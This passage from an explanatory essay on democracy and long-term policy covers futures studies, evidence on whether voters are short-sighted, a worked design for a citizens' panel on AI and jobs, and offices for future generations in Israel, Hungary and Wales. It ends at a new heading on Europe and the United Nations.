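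White does not reject forecasting altogether, and told LSE that understanding climate change takes science and precision. But he still worries about who decides what is possible. People who benefit from the present order have a reason to call every alternative absurd. A forecast that assumes current policies will continue cannot be used to prove them wrong, because it leaves out what voters might do.

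Conditional forecasts are more useful here. Forecasters could estimate how many former clerks would have work in 2035, and how many hours they would work, under each party's plan. Voters would then decide which result they preferred. The choice of which results to estimate could still be biased, since a list that included wages but not free time would favour the first party. Both parties should therefore help write the list.

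### Forums, workshops and assemblies

Some futures researchers had wanted a public choice of this kind since the 1960s. De Jouvenel ended *The Art of Conjecture* by proposing a "surmising forum", a permanent institution where experts from very different fields would combine their specialised forecasts into broader ones. He also wanted forecasters to explain where their predictions came from. Otherwise, people could only set one opinion about the future against another and wait to see which was right.

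De Jouvenel hoped to help citizens as well as statesmen see trouble coming, but his forum was for experts. Farsight's *Futures By Democracy or Design?* describes him as a conservative who distrusted the masses and saw expert conjecture as protection against their radical impulses. His forum would have made forecasters' reasoning easier to criticise without giving citizens any part in the choice. The idea was still in circulation in July 1976, when Futuribles reprinted his text on the forum in an issue that also contained a discussion of public debate and collective choice.

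The same issue included an interview with Robert Jungk, who trusted ordinary people much more. In Jungk's future workshops, a group first lists what is wrong with, say, its neighbourhood. The members then imagine how it could be if money, law and power were no obstacle, and nobody may object that an idea is impractical. Finally, they ask which parts they could achieve, and how. This order protects unusual ideas from early criticism, but the group considers feasibility late and relies on what its members happen to know. Citizens' groups in German-speaking countries took up the method, and Scandinavian researchers used it to involve workers in designing computer systems. It suits decisions about a street or a workplace better than national decisions about nuclear power or AI.

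In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler argued that technical experts should not set a society's long-range goals by themselves. He proposed assemblies in cities and neighbourhoods where the public would set these goals, and called this anticipatory democracy. Hawaii, Iowa and Washington State held public exercises in this spirit in the 1970s, but they were advisory, so legislators could ignore the results.

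### Sweden's attempt to choose a future

Sweden went further by putting futures studies inside the government. The country's academy of engineering sciences made the first proposal in 1967, emphasising technology and defence. The Liberal Party objected, wanting an institute independent of both business and socialist planners, and a federation of white-collar unions complained of "meritocratic attitudes" (Andersson, *Choosing Futures*, 2006).

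In 1971 the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, appointed a group led by Alva Myrdal, a government minister. Palme feared that a few powerful interests would monopolize the study of the future and persuade small countries that their development was already settled. The other members were all scholars and experts, which made some of them uncomfortable. At the first meeting the historian Birgitta Odén said she was uneasy about "a select group of top scholars" producing values for everyone else, and Myrdal worried about "future dictators".

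Their report, *To Choose a Future*, came out in August 1972. The group wanted researchers to present several possible futures in a way that let citizens compare them, and to reveal the values behind their forecasts. It also wanted them to show which developments politics could and could not change. White's account needs this knowledge of reachable futures. The group thought researchers had a special duty to people with little power, including the poor, the disabled and the unborn.

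One member, the geographer Torsten Hägerstrand, proposed making such limits concrete by replacing the economic budget in national planning with a "time budget", which would put human time at the centre instead of economic growth. Nobody can be in two places at once or have more than 24 hours in a day, and people need some of those hours for rest and for looking after children. Planners who assume constant economic growth may therefore be counting on hours that people do not have.

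The Swedish government set up a Secretariat for Futures Studies in 1973, at first attached to the prime minister's office. Its best-known work, *Solar versus Nuclear* (1978), described two paths for the country's energy supply. *Governing the future* (Andersson and Keizer, 2014) explains that the writers compared the dependencies each path would create, how far it would lock the country in, and its long-term effects on society. The writers offered the scenarios as a basis for public choice instead of saying which was more likely. The book sold 25,000 copies, and Andersson and Keizer credit it with preparing the ground for the 1980 referendum on nuclear power.

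The book's effect on the vote is hard to judge, because the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania had alarmed people the year before. The ballot also offered a narrower choice than the book had, since all three options would eventually have ended nuclear power. The referendum was only advisory, and in 2014 Andersson and Keizer wrote that Sweden had still not carried out the result. Later governments may have neglected the voters' decision, or they may have responded sensibly to new information, such as stronger evidence about climate change.

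The Secretariat gradually moved away from the center of government. The Liberals objected that a Social Democratic government had created an agency to promote socialist futures from within its own offices. In 1975 the Secretariat gained a representative from parliament, and around 1980 it moved to a research council. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *History of the Institute*, it became an independent institute in 1987. This answered the Liberals' objection but left the researchers further from decisions. *Framtidens fragmentering* (Haikola, 2023) finds that the researchers' outlook had also changed. In the early 1970s they believed that Swedes could shape their own future, but by the end of the decade they mostly described international developments to which Sweden would have to adjust.

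The Netherlands created a futures body in the same year as Myrdal's report but ran it very differently. A committee of mostly professors and senior officials had planned it, largely behind closed doors. Critics in a humanist and church-based group called the first proposal a "pact" between policymakers and experts. The new body, the Scientific Council for Government Policy, tried to predict the future of Dutch society as a whole, using 16 studies. This proved too difficult, so the council extended current trends under two assumptions about economic growth: about 3 per cent a year, or a gradual fall to zero by 2000. Prime Minister Joop den Uyl complained that the forecast left out the possibility of political change. The council eventually gave up futures studies.

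Andersson and Keizer link the different results to public participation, but two countries are too few to establish this. The comparison also does not entirely favour Sweden, since the Swedish Secretariat lost its role as a government adviser despite its public hearings, while the Dutch council kept that role.

Citizens who choose among futures also depend on the people who write the options. Farsight gives a current example from the European Union, where citizens took part in a Conference on the Future of Europe in 2022. The European Commission's foresight work is also meant to promote a preferable future, one with a stronger union. A citizen who wants a weaker union might reasonably ask who will write that scenario, as Sweden's Liberals asked who would write the non-socialist ones. One answer would be to give opposition parties the money and data to commission their own scenarios.

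## Whether citizens are short-sighted and what deliberation changes

Giving citizens a choice of futures will achieve little if they always choose whatever costs least this year. Many scholars think that they do, and that elections make governments equally short-sighted. MacKenzie calls this the "democratic myopia thesis" and separates five arguments that people tend to run together:

- Voters prefer benefits they can have soon.
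- Elections come too often for politicians to gain from long-term policies.
- Powerful businesses care mostly about short-term profits.
- Long-term problems are too complex for democracies to deal with well.
- Future people cannot vote or speak.

Each argument implies a different remedy. Longer terms of office would not help if voters are impatient, nor would persuading voters if a few companies can block any policy they oppose.

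### Elections, businesses and people not yet born

MacKenzie uses an example to show that elections can cause short-sightedness even when voters are patient. In the example, a government can afford only one of two plans, which cost the same and are equally popular. An economic stimulus would produce results before the next election, while better schools would produce them over 15 to 30 years. The government has good reason to choose the stimulus because it could point to the results when it seeks re-election, whereas a rival might cancel the school plan or be in office when the benefits arrive.

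MacKenzie replies that elections are only one part of democracy. Courts, unions, protests and referendums also influence policy, and they don't follow the electoral calendar. These channels remove one cause of short-sightedness, but they don't give anyone a reason to look ahead. Protesters, for example, can demand cheaper petrol as easily as a stable climate.

Businesses influence governments directly, through donations and lobbying, and indirectly, because ministers fear that investment will go elsewhere. MacKenzie points out that this influence matters most when a policy puts its costs on a few companies that can easily move. Businesses may even support long-term spending on schools, which saves them the cost of training people. By this reasoning, AI companies have a strong motive to fight a rule that delays their new models, but little motive to fight retraining paid for out of general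 taxes. MacKenzie adds that a system in which a few companies get their way is not democratic enough, so their influence is a poor argument against democracy. Limits on campaign donations would reduce direct influence, but not the fear of losing investment.

The absence of future people matters for nuclear waste, but much less for pensions or schools, where most of those affected are already alive. Many decisions about AI are closer to pensions. Someone who is 20 in 2026 can vote now and will be 44 in 2050. But Setälä notes that people rarely feel empathy for those they can describe only in abstract or statistical terms. This also applies to the clerks who will lose their jobs in 2035, since nobody knows yet who they are.

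If democracy caused short-sightedness, autocracies should do better. MacKenzie doubts that they would, because a dictator can set up a fund for the future and then raid it, and citizens will have few ways to object. Gregor Robertson, then mayor of Vancouver, suggested in 2010 that autocracies do have an advantage, praising China's "radical dramatic action" on climate change and saying that elected Western governments were afraid to act. He later had to retract the remarks.

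The available evidence also counts against the case for autocracy. Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), compared 128 countries and found that the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies. Differences in democracy statistically accounted for 36 per cent of the variation between countries, and the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for income, inequality, corruption and several other factors. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that elections are the main obstacle to long-term policy, although a correlation cannot show that democracy caused the better policies, and energy is only one long-term problem.

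### Disaster relief and disaster preparation

The best-known evidence that voters are short-sighted comes from US disaster spending. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared changes in federal disaster spending with changes in the presidential vote within more than 3,000 counties, across the five elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for national swings. It distinguished relief spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness spending beforehand, on things like flood protection and earthquake planning.

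Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.8 percentage points, and the party gained roughly one vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of it prevented, on average, about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. An extra dollar would prevent somewhat less, since governments probably fund the most urgent projects first.

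Federal spending followed the same pattern as the votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on disaster preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but their own checks suggest that time was not the main reason voters failed to reward disaster preparedness. If voters had short memories, relief in the year before an election should have won more votes than earlier relief, but it did not. Voters also did not reward projects that a president started and finished within one term, so confusion about who deserved credit doesn't explain much either.

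Voters' response did depend on who received the money. They rewarded relief paid to individuals but not relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending, 99.6 per cent, also went on shared needs. A farmer who receives a cheque knows what the government has done, while a family whose house did not flood may never find out that a new flood wall saved it.

More recent evidence supports this more generous view of voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports a survey experiment in which the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. Expressing interest in a survey is easy, but the two results are compatible if people value preparation when somebody mentions it and overlook it when they vote. A government that prevents an AI accident will have the same difficulty getting credit, and may need to tell voters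 what its testers found and fixed.

### Impatience or distrust

Voting records cannot show why people undervalue a distant benefit. They may be impatient and want benefits soon, even if later ones are certain to arrive, or they may be willing to wait but doubt that politicians will keep their promise. MacKenzie stresses that the difference matters in practice, because better guarantees might persuade distrustful people but would not persuade impatient ones.

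Impatience can be hard to tell apart from doubt that the government will keep its promises. Suppose a plan costs a citizen £100 now and promises £300 later, and the citizen thinks there is a 20 per cent chance in every five-year parliament that the government will cancel it. If the money is due in five years, the promise is worth 0.8 × £300, or £240. If it is due in 40 years, the plan has to survive eight parliaments, so the promise is worth only 0.8⁸ × £300, or about £50. Even a perfectly patient citizen would therefore support the five-year plan and reject the 40-year one. If a legal guarantee cut the risk to 5 per cent in each parliament, the 40-year promise would be worth about £199, and the citizen would support that plan too.

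Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They asked 1,067 American adults about a plan to protect Social Security, the US public pension, from a future shortage of money. The plan would slightly raise taxes and cut pensions now to avoid much larger tax rises and pension cuts later. They randomly assigned each person to read that the shortage would arrive in 5, 10 or 40 years.

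On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.10 higher when the shortage was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away. Having a college degree was associated with a difference of about the same size, so people discounted the future but did not ignore it. The true effect of a 40-year wait may be larger, because half the people who read that the shortage was 40 years away still expected it within about 20 years.

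Distrust of government seemed to explain most of the effect of delay. Among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, moving the benefits from 5 to 40 years away lowered willingness to pay by 18 points on a 100-point scale. Among everyone else, timing had no detectable effect.

One reason for caution is that Jacobs and Matthews found this pattern only after trying several measures. Neither a standard set of questions about trust in government nor a question about whether politicians are crooked revealed it. The 18-point figure also comes only from people who had not read a reassurance that the plan would work. When researchers analyze a result in many ways, some large differences will appear by chance.

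The published version, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future? (2012)*, includes a second round of the survey and reaches a similar conclusion. It found little evidence of impatience and attributed much of the effect to uncertainty about whether the policy would work and whether politicians would stick to it. Jacobs and Matthews's summary for general readers, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), reports that describing the reform as easy to carry out made timing matter less.

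They also describe follow-up studies that suggest what governments could do. Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for schools or the environment if the money went into a trust fund legally reserved for that purpose. They were much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, develop this into a theory that support for public investment depends partly on the institutions that will carry it out.

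The complexity of long-term problems seems to be part of the obstacle. In the Social Security experiment, people took account of timing in a fairly complicated reform, but making later benefits larger to compensate for the longer wait had no detectable effect, perhaps because the calculation was too hard. People also care a lot about how they will pay. MacKenzie cites an American survey in which large majorities supported stricter fuel-efficiency standards for cars but only 17 per cent supported a higher petrol tax. In Britain, 68 per cent said they would drive less to limit climate change, but 37 per cent said they would pay more for petrol.

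These studies suggest that voters' impatience is exaggerated. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, another survey experiment, also found only a slight preference for quicker rewards, even though the slower ones would take several electoral cycles to arrive. A government that wants people to pay now for protection against AI in the 2030s should probably focus more on proving that the money will still be there than on describing the danger vividly.

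### Voting on a shared resource

Hauser and colleagues asked instead whether a minority can ruin the outcome even when most people are willing to leave something for the future, and whether voting would stop that minority.

In the experiment, people played in groups of five, called generations. The first group received a pool of 100 units worth real money, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance of another one. Players gained nothing from leaving units behind, because the next group could not pay them back.

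When players could each choose how much to take, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four had a full pool to pass on, and no full pool reached the fourth generation.

Hauser and colleagues then ran 20 more games in which each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median, the middle proposal of the five. All 20 pools survived to the end of their games.

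The rule is so effective because a restrained majority is enough to preserve the pool. Suppose three players choose 10 units and two choose 20. Without a vote, they take 70 in total and destroy the pool. With a vote, each takes the middle proposal of 10, so they take 50 in total and the pool refills. If greedy players always choose 20 and the others exactly 10, voting reduces the number of restrained players needed from five to three.

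| Share of players who are restrained | Chance the pool survives one generation | Chance it survives five |
|---|---|---|
| 68%, no vote | 15% | Under 0.01% |
| 68%, median vote | 81% | 35% |
| 88%, median vote | 99% | 93% |

Voting also changed what people chose, raising the share of restrained players from 68 to 88 per cent (last row). Many people will make a sacrifice if others do the same but don't want to be the only one. A binding vote removes that risk because everyone in the group receives the same amount.

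To be effective, the vote had to bind everyone. In another version, three players were bound by a vote among themselves while the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, only 1.5 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84 per cent under the full one. Hauser and colleagues liken the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A country that restricts its own AI developers while its rivals carry on would be in a similar position.

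Real limits are seldom as clear as 50 units. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) therefore told some players that the pool would refill if they took no more than 40 units, and told others only that the limit was between 30 and 50. The table shows how often a group that inherited a full pool left one for the next generation.

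| Rule | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Each player decides | 17% | 23% |
| Binding median vote | 88% | 85% |

Voting worked nearly as well when the limit was uncertain. The experiment was small, with ten pools for each combination, and players could earn at most a dollar on top of their fee. Balmford and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which players cooperated less when they elected representatives to decide for them. The evidence therefore favours binding direct votes and is much less informative about parliaments.

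The game also leaves out most of what makes AI policy difficult. Its players knew that taking less would help the next group, but people who want to help future generations disagree about whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Even if voting restrains a selfish minority, a well-meaning majority still has to work out which policy is safe.

### Why discussion might help

Players in these games could vote but not argue. MacKenzie thinks argument itself favours the future, for reasons that do not depend on people being unselfish.

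In a public discussion, speakers need reasons that others can accept. "This policy suits me" will persuade very few people, so speakers appeal to a broader interest. Future generations are ideal because nearly everyone regards them as innocent and vulnerable. People alive today disagree on most long-term issues, and at least one side can gain by claiming to protect the future.

Once somebody makes that claim, the others have to answer it, even if the speaker is insincere. Suppose a politician opposes government borrowing because our grandchildren will have to repay the debt. An opponent may say the politician only wants to keep taxes low for rich friends. The politician can reply that, even if this is true, the opponent still has not explained why the debt will not hurt the grandchildren. Speakers who expect such a challenge will prepare for it, and some may come to believe what they first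 said for effect.

MacKenzie accepts that this will fail if people do not know a policy's long-term effects, or if everyone alive has the same interest in ignoring them. The first exception is important for AI, where experts disagree about those effects, and it is a strong reason to give citizens good forecasts before they deliberate.

A further weakness of MacKenzie's argument is that people who want to speed AI up and people who want to pause it can both claim to be acting for the future. The argument gives good grounds to expect that their debate will be about the future, but not that the better policy will win. It is also political theory, so it explains why deliberation might help without measuring whether it does.

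### Giving future people a spokesperson

Future Design, a Japanese research programme, assigns a participant to speak for future generations. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes an early laboratory experiment by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, in which groups of three students played a game much like the one with the shared pool. In some groups, one student had to act as a deputy for future generations. Those groups chose the sustainable option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others.

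That is a large effect, but the deputy was one of only three people in each group. The instruction may have hinted at what result the researchers hoped for. The students also knew which option was sustainable, so the deputy only had to argue for it. A deputy for the people of 2060 in a debate about AI would first have to work out what those people would want, and might get it wrong.

Future Design has also been used outside the laboratory. In 2015 the town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, asked some residents to plan its future as themselves and others to plan it as though they were living there in 2060. Those given the 2060 role tended to propose bolder plans. How much the role contributed is hard to know, since only a few small groups took part and their members may have differed in other ways. An exercise like this also cannot show whether people keep thinking the same way once they return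 home.

Governments have also started to ask citizens chosen by lot about AI. Belgium invited 60 people to spend three weekends on the subject in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. In March 2024, about 450 people in Taiwan met online to discuss false information, including fraudulent advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. A few months later, Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that made online platforms check who their advertisers were. The government had its own reasons to act against fraud, so the assembly may have had only a modest influence on the law.

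The Taiwanese participants could look at the advertisements themselves, whereas citizens who discuss the AI of 2040 depend entirely on their briefing.

### A worked design for a panel on AI and jobs

Suppose a parliament is considering a monthly levy on every worker to build an insurance fund for people who lose their jobs to AI. Workers would start paying in 2028, but most of the benefits would come in the 2030s, if at all. Parliament asks for advice from a mini-public of 120 people, chosen by lot and balanced by age, region, education and attitude to AI, who meet for three weekends. The figures in this example are invented, except for the margins of error.

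**Choosing the scenarios.** The labour ministry would run the fund, so it should not choose the scenarios, which could make the fund look necessary or unnecessary. A committee of six chooses them instead. The governing parties appoint two members, the opposition appoints two, and the organisers draw two from the public by lot. Each pair commissions one scenario, and no pair can veto another's. All the scenarios have the same length, cover the same years and describe what happens to jobs, wages and taxes, so that the panel does not favour one merely because it is better written. After the first weekend, the panel can order a fourth if it thinks an important future is missing.

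The panel reads the scenarios on the first weekend and sees no probabilities until the second. The organisers then ask each of three groups of forecasters whether the number of clerical jobs will fall by at least a third by 2036, and show the panel the rival forecasts.

| Forecasters | Median answer | Middle half of answers | What the panel should know about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 45 in 100 | 20 to 70 | Many work for AI companies |
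| Labour economists | 15 in 100 | 5 to 30 | Most study past technologies |
| Generalists with good records | 25 in 100 | 10 to 40 | Their records cover only short-range questions |

The organisers do not average the three medians, because an average of 28 would hide the most useful fact in the table, which is that the researchers think a large loss of jobs is three times as likely as the economists do. A member of each group comes to explain why. Each must also say what they expect to happen by the end of 2029, so that the panel and parliament will know whose view the news supports.

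Panel members then write down their own estimates in private, and a facilitator checks that each person's probabilities are consistent.

The panel may answer differently if its briefing opens with the cost of the levy rather than with unemployed clerks. The organisers can test this before the panel meets by sending each version to 1,000 people, chosen at random from a larger sample, and asking whether they support the levy. For groups this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points. If support differs by more than that, the organisers rewrite the briefing and test it again.

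They could not do this reliably with the panel itself. Splitting 120 people into two groups of 60 gives a margin of error of about 18 points, so even a serious bias could go unnoticed. Many trials of deliberation are about this small, so when one finds no effect, it may have had too few people to detect one.

The test can detect a difference between two versions but not a fault they share, so one supporter and one opponent of the levy read the final text. Each can add a page of objections.

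The panel sits at 12 tables of ten. At six randomly chosen tables, two members speak for people who will start work in 2040. One panel is too small to show whether this changes anyone's mind, but if several countries or regions used the same rule, researchers could combine the results.

Each member proposes a monthly levy in a secret ballot, and the organisers report the median. One member proposing £500 would raise the average by about £4 but barely move the median. Members vote three times, each time assuming a different chance of large job losses.

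| Chance that a third of clerical jobs go by 2036 | Median levy per month |
|---|---|
| 10% | £2 |
| 30% | £5 |
| 60% | £14 |

Parliament can keep using these answers when the forecasts change. They also show whether the panel is future-sensitive. If the median were £5 in every row, the organisers would need to ask whether members had a good reason for wanting the same levy in all three cases or had ignored the forecasts.

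Members also vote on two ways of holding the money, in the general budget or in a separate fund that the law reserves for displaced workers. If they would pay £3 for the first and £9 for the second, they are worried about what politicians will do with the money, and parliament could win their support by reserving it in law. If they would pay £3 for both, a legal guarantee is unlikely to help.

The players in the resource game had to obey their vote, but this vote is advisory. Parliament should promise beforehand to publish its reply and to explain any part of the advice it rejects.

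A year later, the organisers ask the same questions of the panel and of another 120 people who had agreed to take part but were not picked in the lottery. If the panel's support for the levy has returned to its starting level, the weekends had no lasting effect on it. If support has risen by the same amount in both groups, events in the news are a more likely cause than the weekends.

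## Institutions that speak for future people

At half the tables of the panel on AI and jobs, two members would speak for people who start work in 2040, a role that would end with the third weekend. Some countries have made such a role permanent, with an office, a budget and legal powers. These institutions mainly address neglect by giving people who are absent from politics an advocate, a vote or a legal claim, which makes it harder for politicians to ignore needs they already understand.

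### The argument for a representative

The argument has four premises:

1. Decisions made now will seriously affect people who are not yet born.
2. People whom a decision seriously affects should have a say in it, or at least somebody to press their interests.
3. Future people cannot vote, campaign or complain, and living people will not reliably do it for them.
4. A representative could win more weight for their interests without doing greater harm to democracy.

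The first premise is hard to deny, though the philosopher Derek Parfit raised a puzzle about it. Large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. Someone born into a polluted world might not have existed under a cleaner policy, so they can hardly complain that the pollution made them worse off. The usual reply is that a government can wrong future people by leaving them without clean water, whoever they turn out to be.

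The second premise may prove too much, because a country's emissions and AI models also affect foreigners, who have no vote there either. But foreigners have governments that can bargain, sue and retaliate. Caney points out that democracy normally works well because the people affected by a policy can report how it is going and punish leaders who ignore them. Future people can do neither, so anyone who expects a democracy to treat them as well as if they had taken part is giving up two of the best arguments for democracy.

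Critics mostly attack the fourth premise. One objection is that future people cannot authorise their representative or remove one who betrays them, as voters can with a member of parliament. Defenders compare the representative to a child's guardian, whom a court appoints and can dismiss for misconduct. The comparison is imperfect because the representative is supposed to resist the same living voters and politicians who would decide on the dismissal.

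Smith (2023), in *Deepening Democracy for the Long Term*, also worries that most proposals of this kind are elitist and hand power to the existing political class. Smith wants offices for future generations to involve many different communities, because each will notice different dangers to future people. An office with public support is also harder to ignore. Involving these communities gives the representative better judgement and some allies, but it still does not give future people any control.

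Another objection is that nobody knows what future people will want. A representative can defend breathable air or working courts without knowing future people's tastes, but this reply is weaker for AI. People in 2080 might be grateful that their grandparents slowed AI down, or angry that the delay left them without a cure for dementia.

The third objection is that present voters lose power. How much they lose depends on the representative's powers. Suppose a parliament of 100 has 90 elected members and 10 who sit for future people and vote together. A bill could then pass with the support of only 41 elected members, even if the other 49 opposed it. A representative who can only advise leaves present voters' voting power unchanged. A parliament could not allot seats by population, because future people may vastly outnumber the living, and their representatives would then win every vote.

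The argument for giving future people an advocate does not apply to much of the potential harm from AI. If AI destroys jobs or causes a disaster in 2029, most of the victims will be people who can vote today. They need politicians to pay attention, and an advocate for the unborn may or may not help with that. The case for such an advocate is strongest for decisions that later voters could not undo, such as letting one company gain lasting control over superintelligence.

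### Three offices and what became of them

Israel, Hungary and Wales each gave one person the job of speaking for future generations.

| | Israel, 2001–2006 | Hungary, 2008–2011 | Wales, since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Effects of new laws on future generations | Mainly the environment | Social, economic, environmental and cultural well-being |
| Main powers | Could delay legislation | An ombudsman's power to investigate complaints | Advises, reviews and recommends |
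| Independence | Worked inside parliament | Elected by parliament | Ministers appoint and fund the office |
| Fate | Ended after one term | A new government abolished the post | Still exists |

Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop, used Israel as a warning in their evidence to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review of the Welsh law by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament. They said the Israeli commissioner's considerable powers, including the power to delay laws, ultimately led to the post being disbanded. This fits Setälä's suspicion that the commissioner had opposed too many powerful interests.

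Weak offices can be closed as well as strong ones. Caney records the end of Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, a largely advisory body that lasted from 2000 to 2011. Hungary's post was abolished after Viktor Orbán's party won the 2010 election, and a deputy to a general human rights commissioner took over the work. A new government with a large majority can close almost any office. Caney treats this as a basic difficulty of long-term politics, because no lasting authority can hold later governments to a promise.

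A power to delay bills could also either help or harm AI policy. It could give parliament time to study a bill that gives AI companies public data for ever, but it would leave those companies unregulated for longer if it were used on a bill that required safety tests. It would not have affected most of the important decisions about AI so far, because companies made them without any legislation.

### How the Welsh commissioner works

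The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising future generations' ability to meet theirs. Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, counts 55 such bodies, including the Welsh ministers, councils and health boards. Each must set objectives that serve seven national goals, taking account of five "ways of working": thinking long term, preventing problems, joining up policies, collaborating, and involving the public.

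The commissioner serves for seven years. Sophie Howe was the first, and Derek Walker took over in March 2023. The commissioner's strongest power is to conduct a formal review under section 20 of the Act. The public body under review must supply evidence and then take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses a different course of action. Walker told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that in practice bodies must respond to recommendations but need not deliver them.

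Howe carried out both reviews completed by early 2026, one on how public bodies buy goods and services and one on the Welsh Government itself. She told the committee that just threatening a review had sometimes produced action. But reviews are expensive, and a change in accounting rules stopped Walker from saving up for one. The office had a budget of £1.6 million to guide public services that spend almost £30 billion. The committee called the funding problem "unacceptable" and suggested that the Senedd, rather than ministers, should appoint and pay the commissioner.

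Knowledge Hub's *Cymru Can* (2024) lists AI and digital technology as a focus of the commissioner's strategy for 2023 to 2030. It mentions possible gains in healthcare, transport and education, alongside concerns about human rights and fairness, and notes that almost one in five people in Wales lack basic digital skills. These are questions about how public services adopt AI. The commissioner could ask a health board whether it had considered what would happen to its staff or patients if it came to depend on one company's software. The Act gives the commissioner no power over the company, because it places duties only on Welsh public bodies.

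### The M4 relief road

The best-known test of the commissioner's influence was the Welsh Government's plan to build 23 kilometres of motorway south of Newport to relieve congestion on the M4. The route crossed the Gwent Levels, an area of wetlands and old drainage ditches with protected wildlife.

Howe called the plan for the road "ill-conceived", according to BBC News' *M4 relief road*. Howe's (2017) *Summary Proof of Evidence* to the public inquiry argued that the road was not in the best interests of future generations, that ministers had not properly applied the five ways of working, and that £1 billion could do more good elsewhere. *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism* (Clark, 2018) reports that the government's closing submission called Howe's suggestion that the road conflicted with the Act "wholly unwarranted".

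The inquiry sat for 83 days and the inspector sided with the government, but in June 2019 the First Minister refused permission. Drakeford (2019) gave two reasons in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport*. The cabinet had decided that Wales could not afford the road, so there was no case for forcing people to sell their land. Drakeford would also have refused even if the money had been available, because the harm to the environment outweighed the benefits. Howe welcomed the "brave decision" (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019).

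Howe got the result she wanted, but it is hard to say how much she contributed. The second reason resembles her argument, and Drakeford listed the government's well-being objectives, which the Act requires, among the things he had considered. But the first reason was enough to stop the road. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) records that an earlier First Minister had said in 2015 that it would cost "nowhere near" £1 billion; by 2019 the official estimate was £1.57 billion in that year's prices. Environmental groups had made similar objections to Howe's, and the government had declared a climate emergency only weeks before. The previous First Minister's government had heard Howe's evidence and kept supporting the road, which suggests that the change of First Minister and a tighter budget mattered more than she did.

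The case also shows how people confuse misjudgement with neglect. The inspector considered the Levels and expected new ditches and extra land to leave them larger and in better ecological condition in the medium term than in 2019. Drakeford expected a substantial and partly permanent loss. An advocate can demand that ministers give wildlife more weight, but somebody still has to work out which prediction is right. Future residents also had differing interests, since the road would, according to an official assessment, bring moderate benefits to lone parents and deprived communities.

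### What auditors and judges found

Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) found that the Act was changing conversations and influencing some plans, but "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some health bodies' objectives seemed to have little to do with their daily work. Of four new regional committees, only two published their objectives by the legal deadline. Between August 2020 and January 2025, the number of homeless people in temporary accommodation roughly tripled, from 3,577 to 11,203. That rise shows how far Wales was from preventing problems early, one of the five ways of working, but it does not show that the Act failed, because the pandemic and inflation would have strained any system.

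The auditor asked the Welsh Government to explore more ways of encouraging spending on prevention. The government refused, arguing that reserving money for prevention would limit local bodies' freedom to manage their budgets. In a written answer to the Senedd (2026), the responsible minister credited the commissioner's office with helping to bring about a new duty on public bodies to buy goods and services in socially responsible ways. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee of "future-generations washing", in which officials adopt the Act's language and carry on as before. Nearly 350 citizens took part in the committee's consultation. Most knew little about the Act, liked its aims once someone explained them, and felt that public bodies usually ignored their views.

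Campaigners tried to use the Act in court to challenge Neath Port Talbot council's decision to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive School. The council argued that the Act creates general duties, which an individual cannot enforce, and that it had met them anyway (Local Government Lawyer, *Court refuses permission for challenge to decision by Welsh council*). In March 2019 Mrs Justice Lambert refused to let the case proceed. She called the main duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" (BBC News, *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'*) and said the closure was "not inconsistent" with the council's published objectives.

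Some narrower duties may still be enforceable. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that courts often enforce duties to take something into account, and that the Act contains two of these, one on the five ways of working and one on ministers' guidance. Such duties are procedural, so a judge could overturn a decision if a council had never considered its long-term effects, but normally not if it had considered them and gone ahead.

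The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner bring court cases. That would help only if the courts had something definite to enforce. If judges kept treating the main duty as aspirational, the commissioner would lose, as the school's campaigners did, and the public would pay for the case.

### Europe and the United Nations

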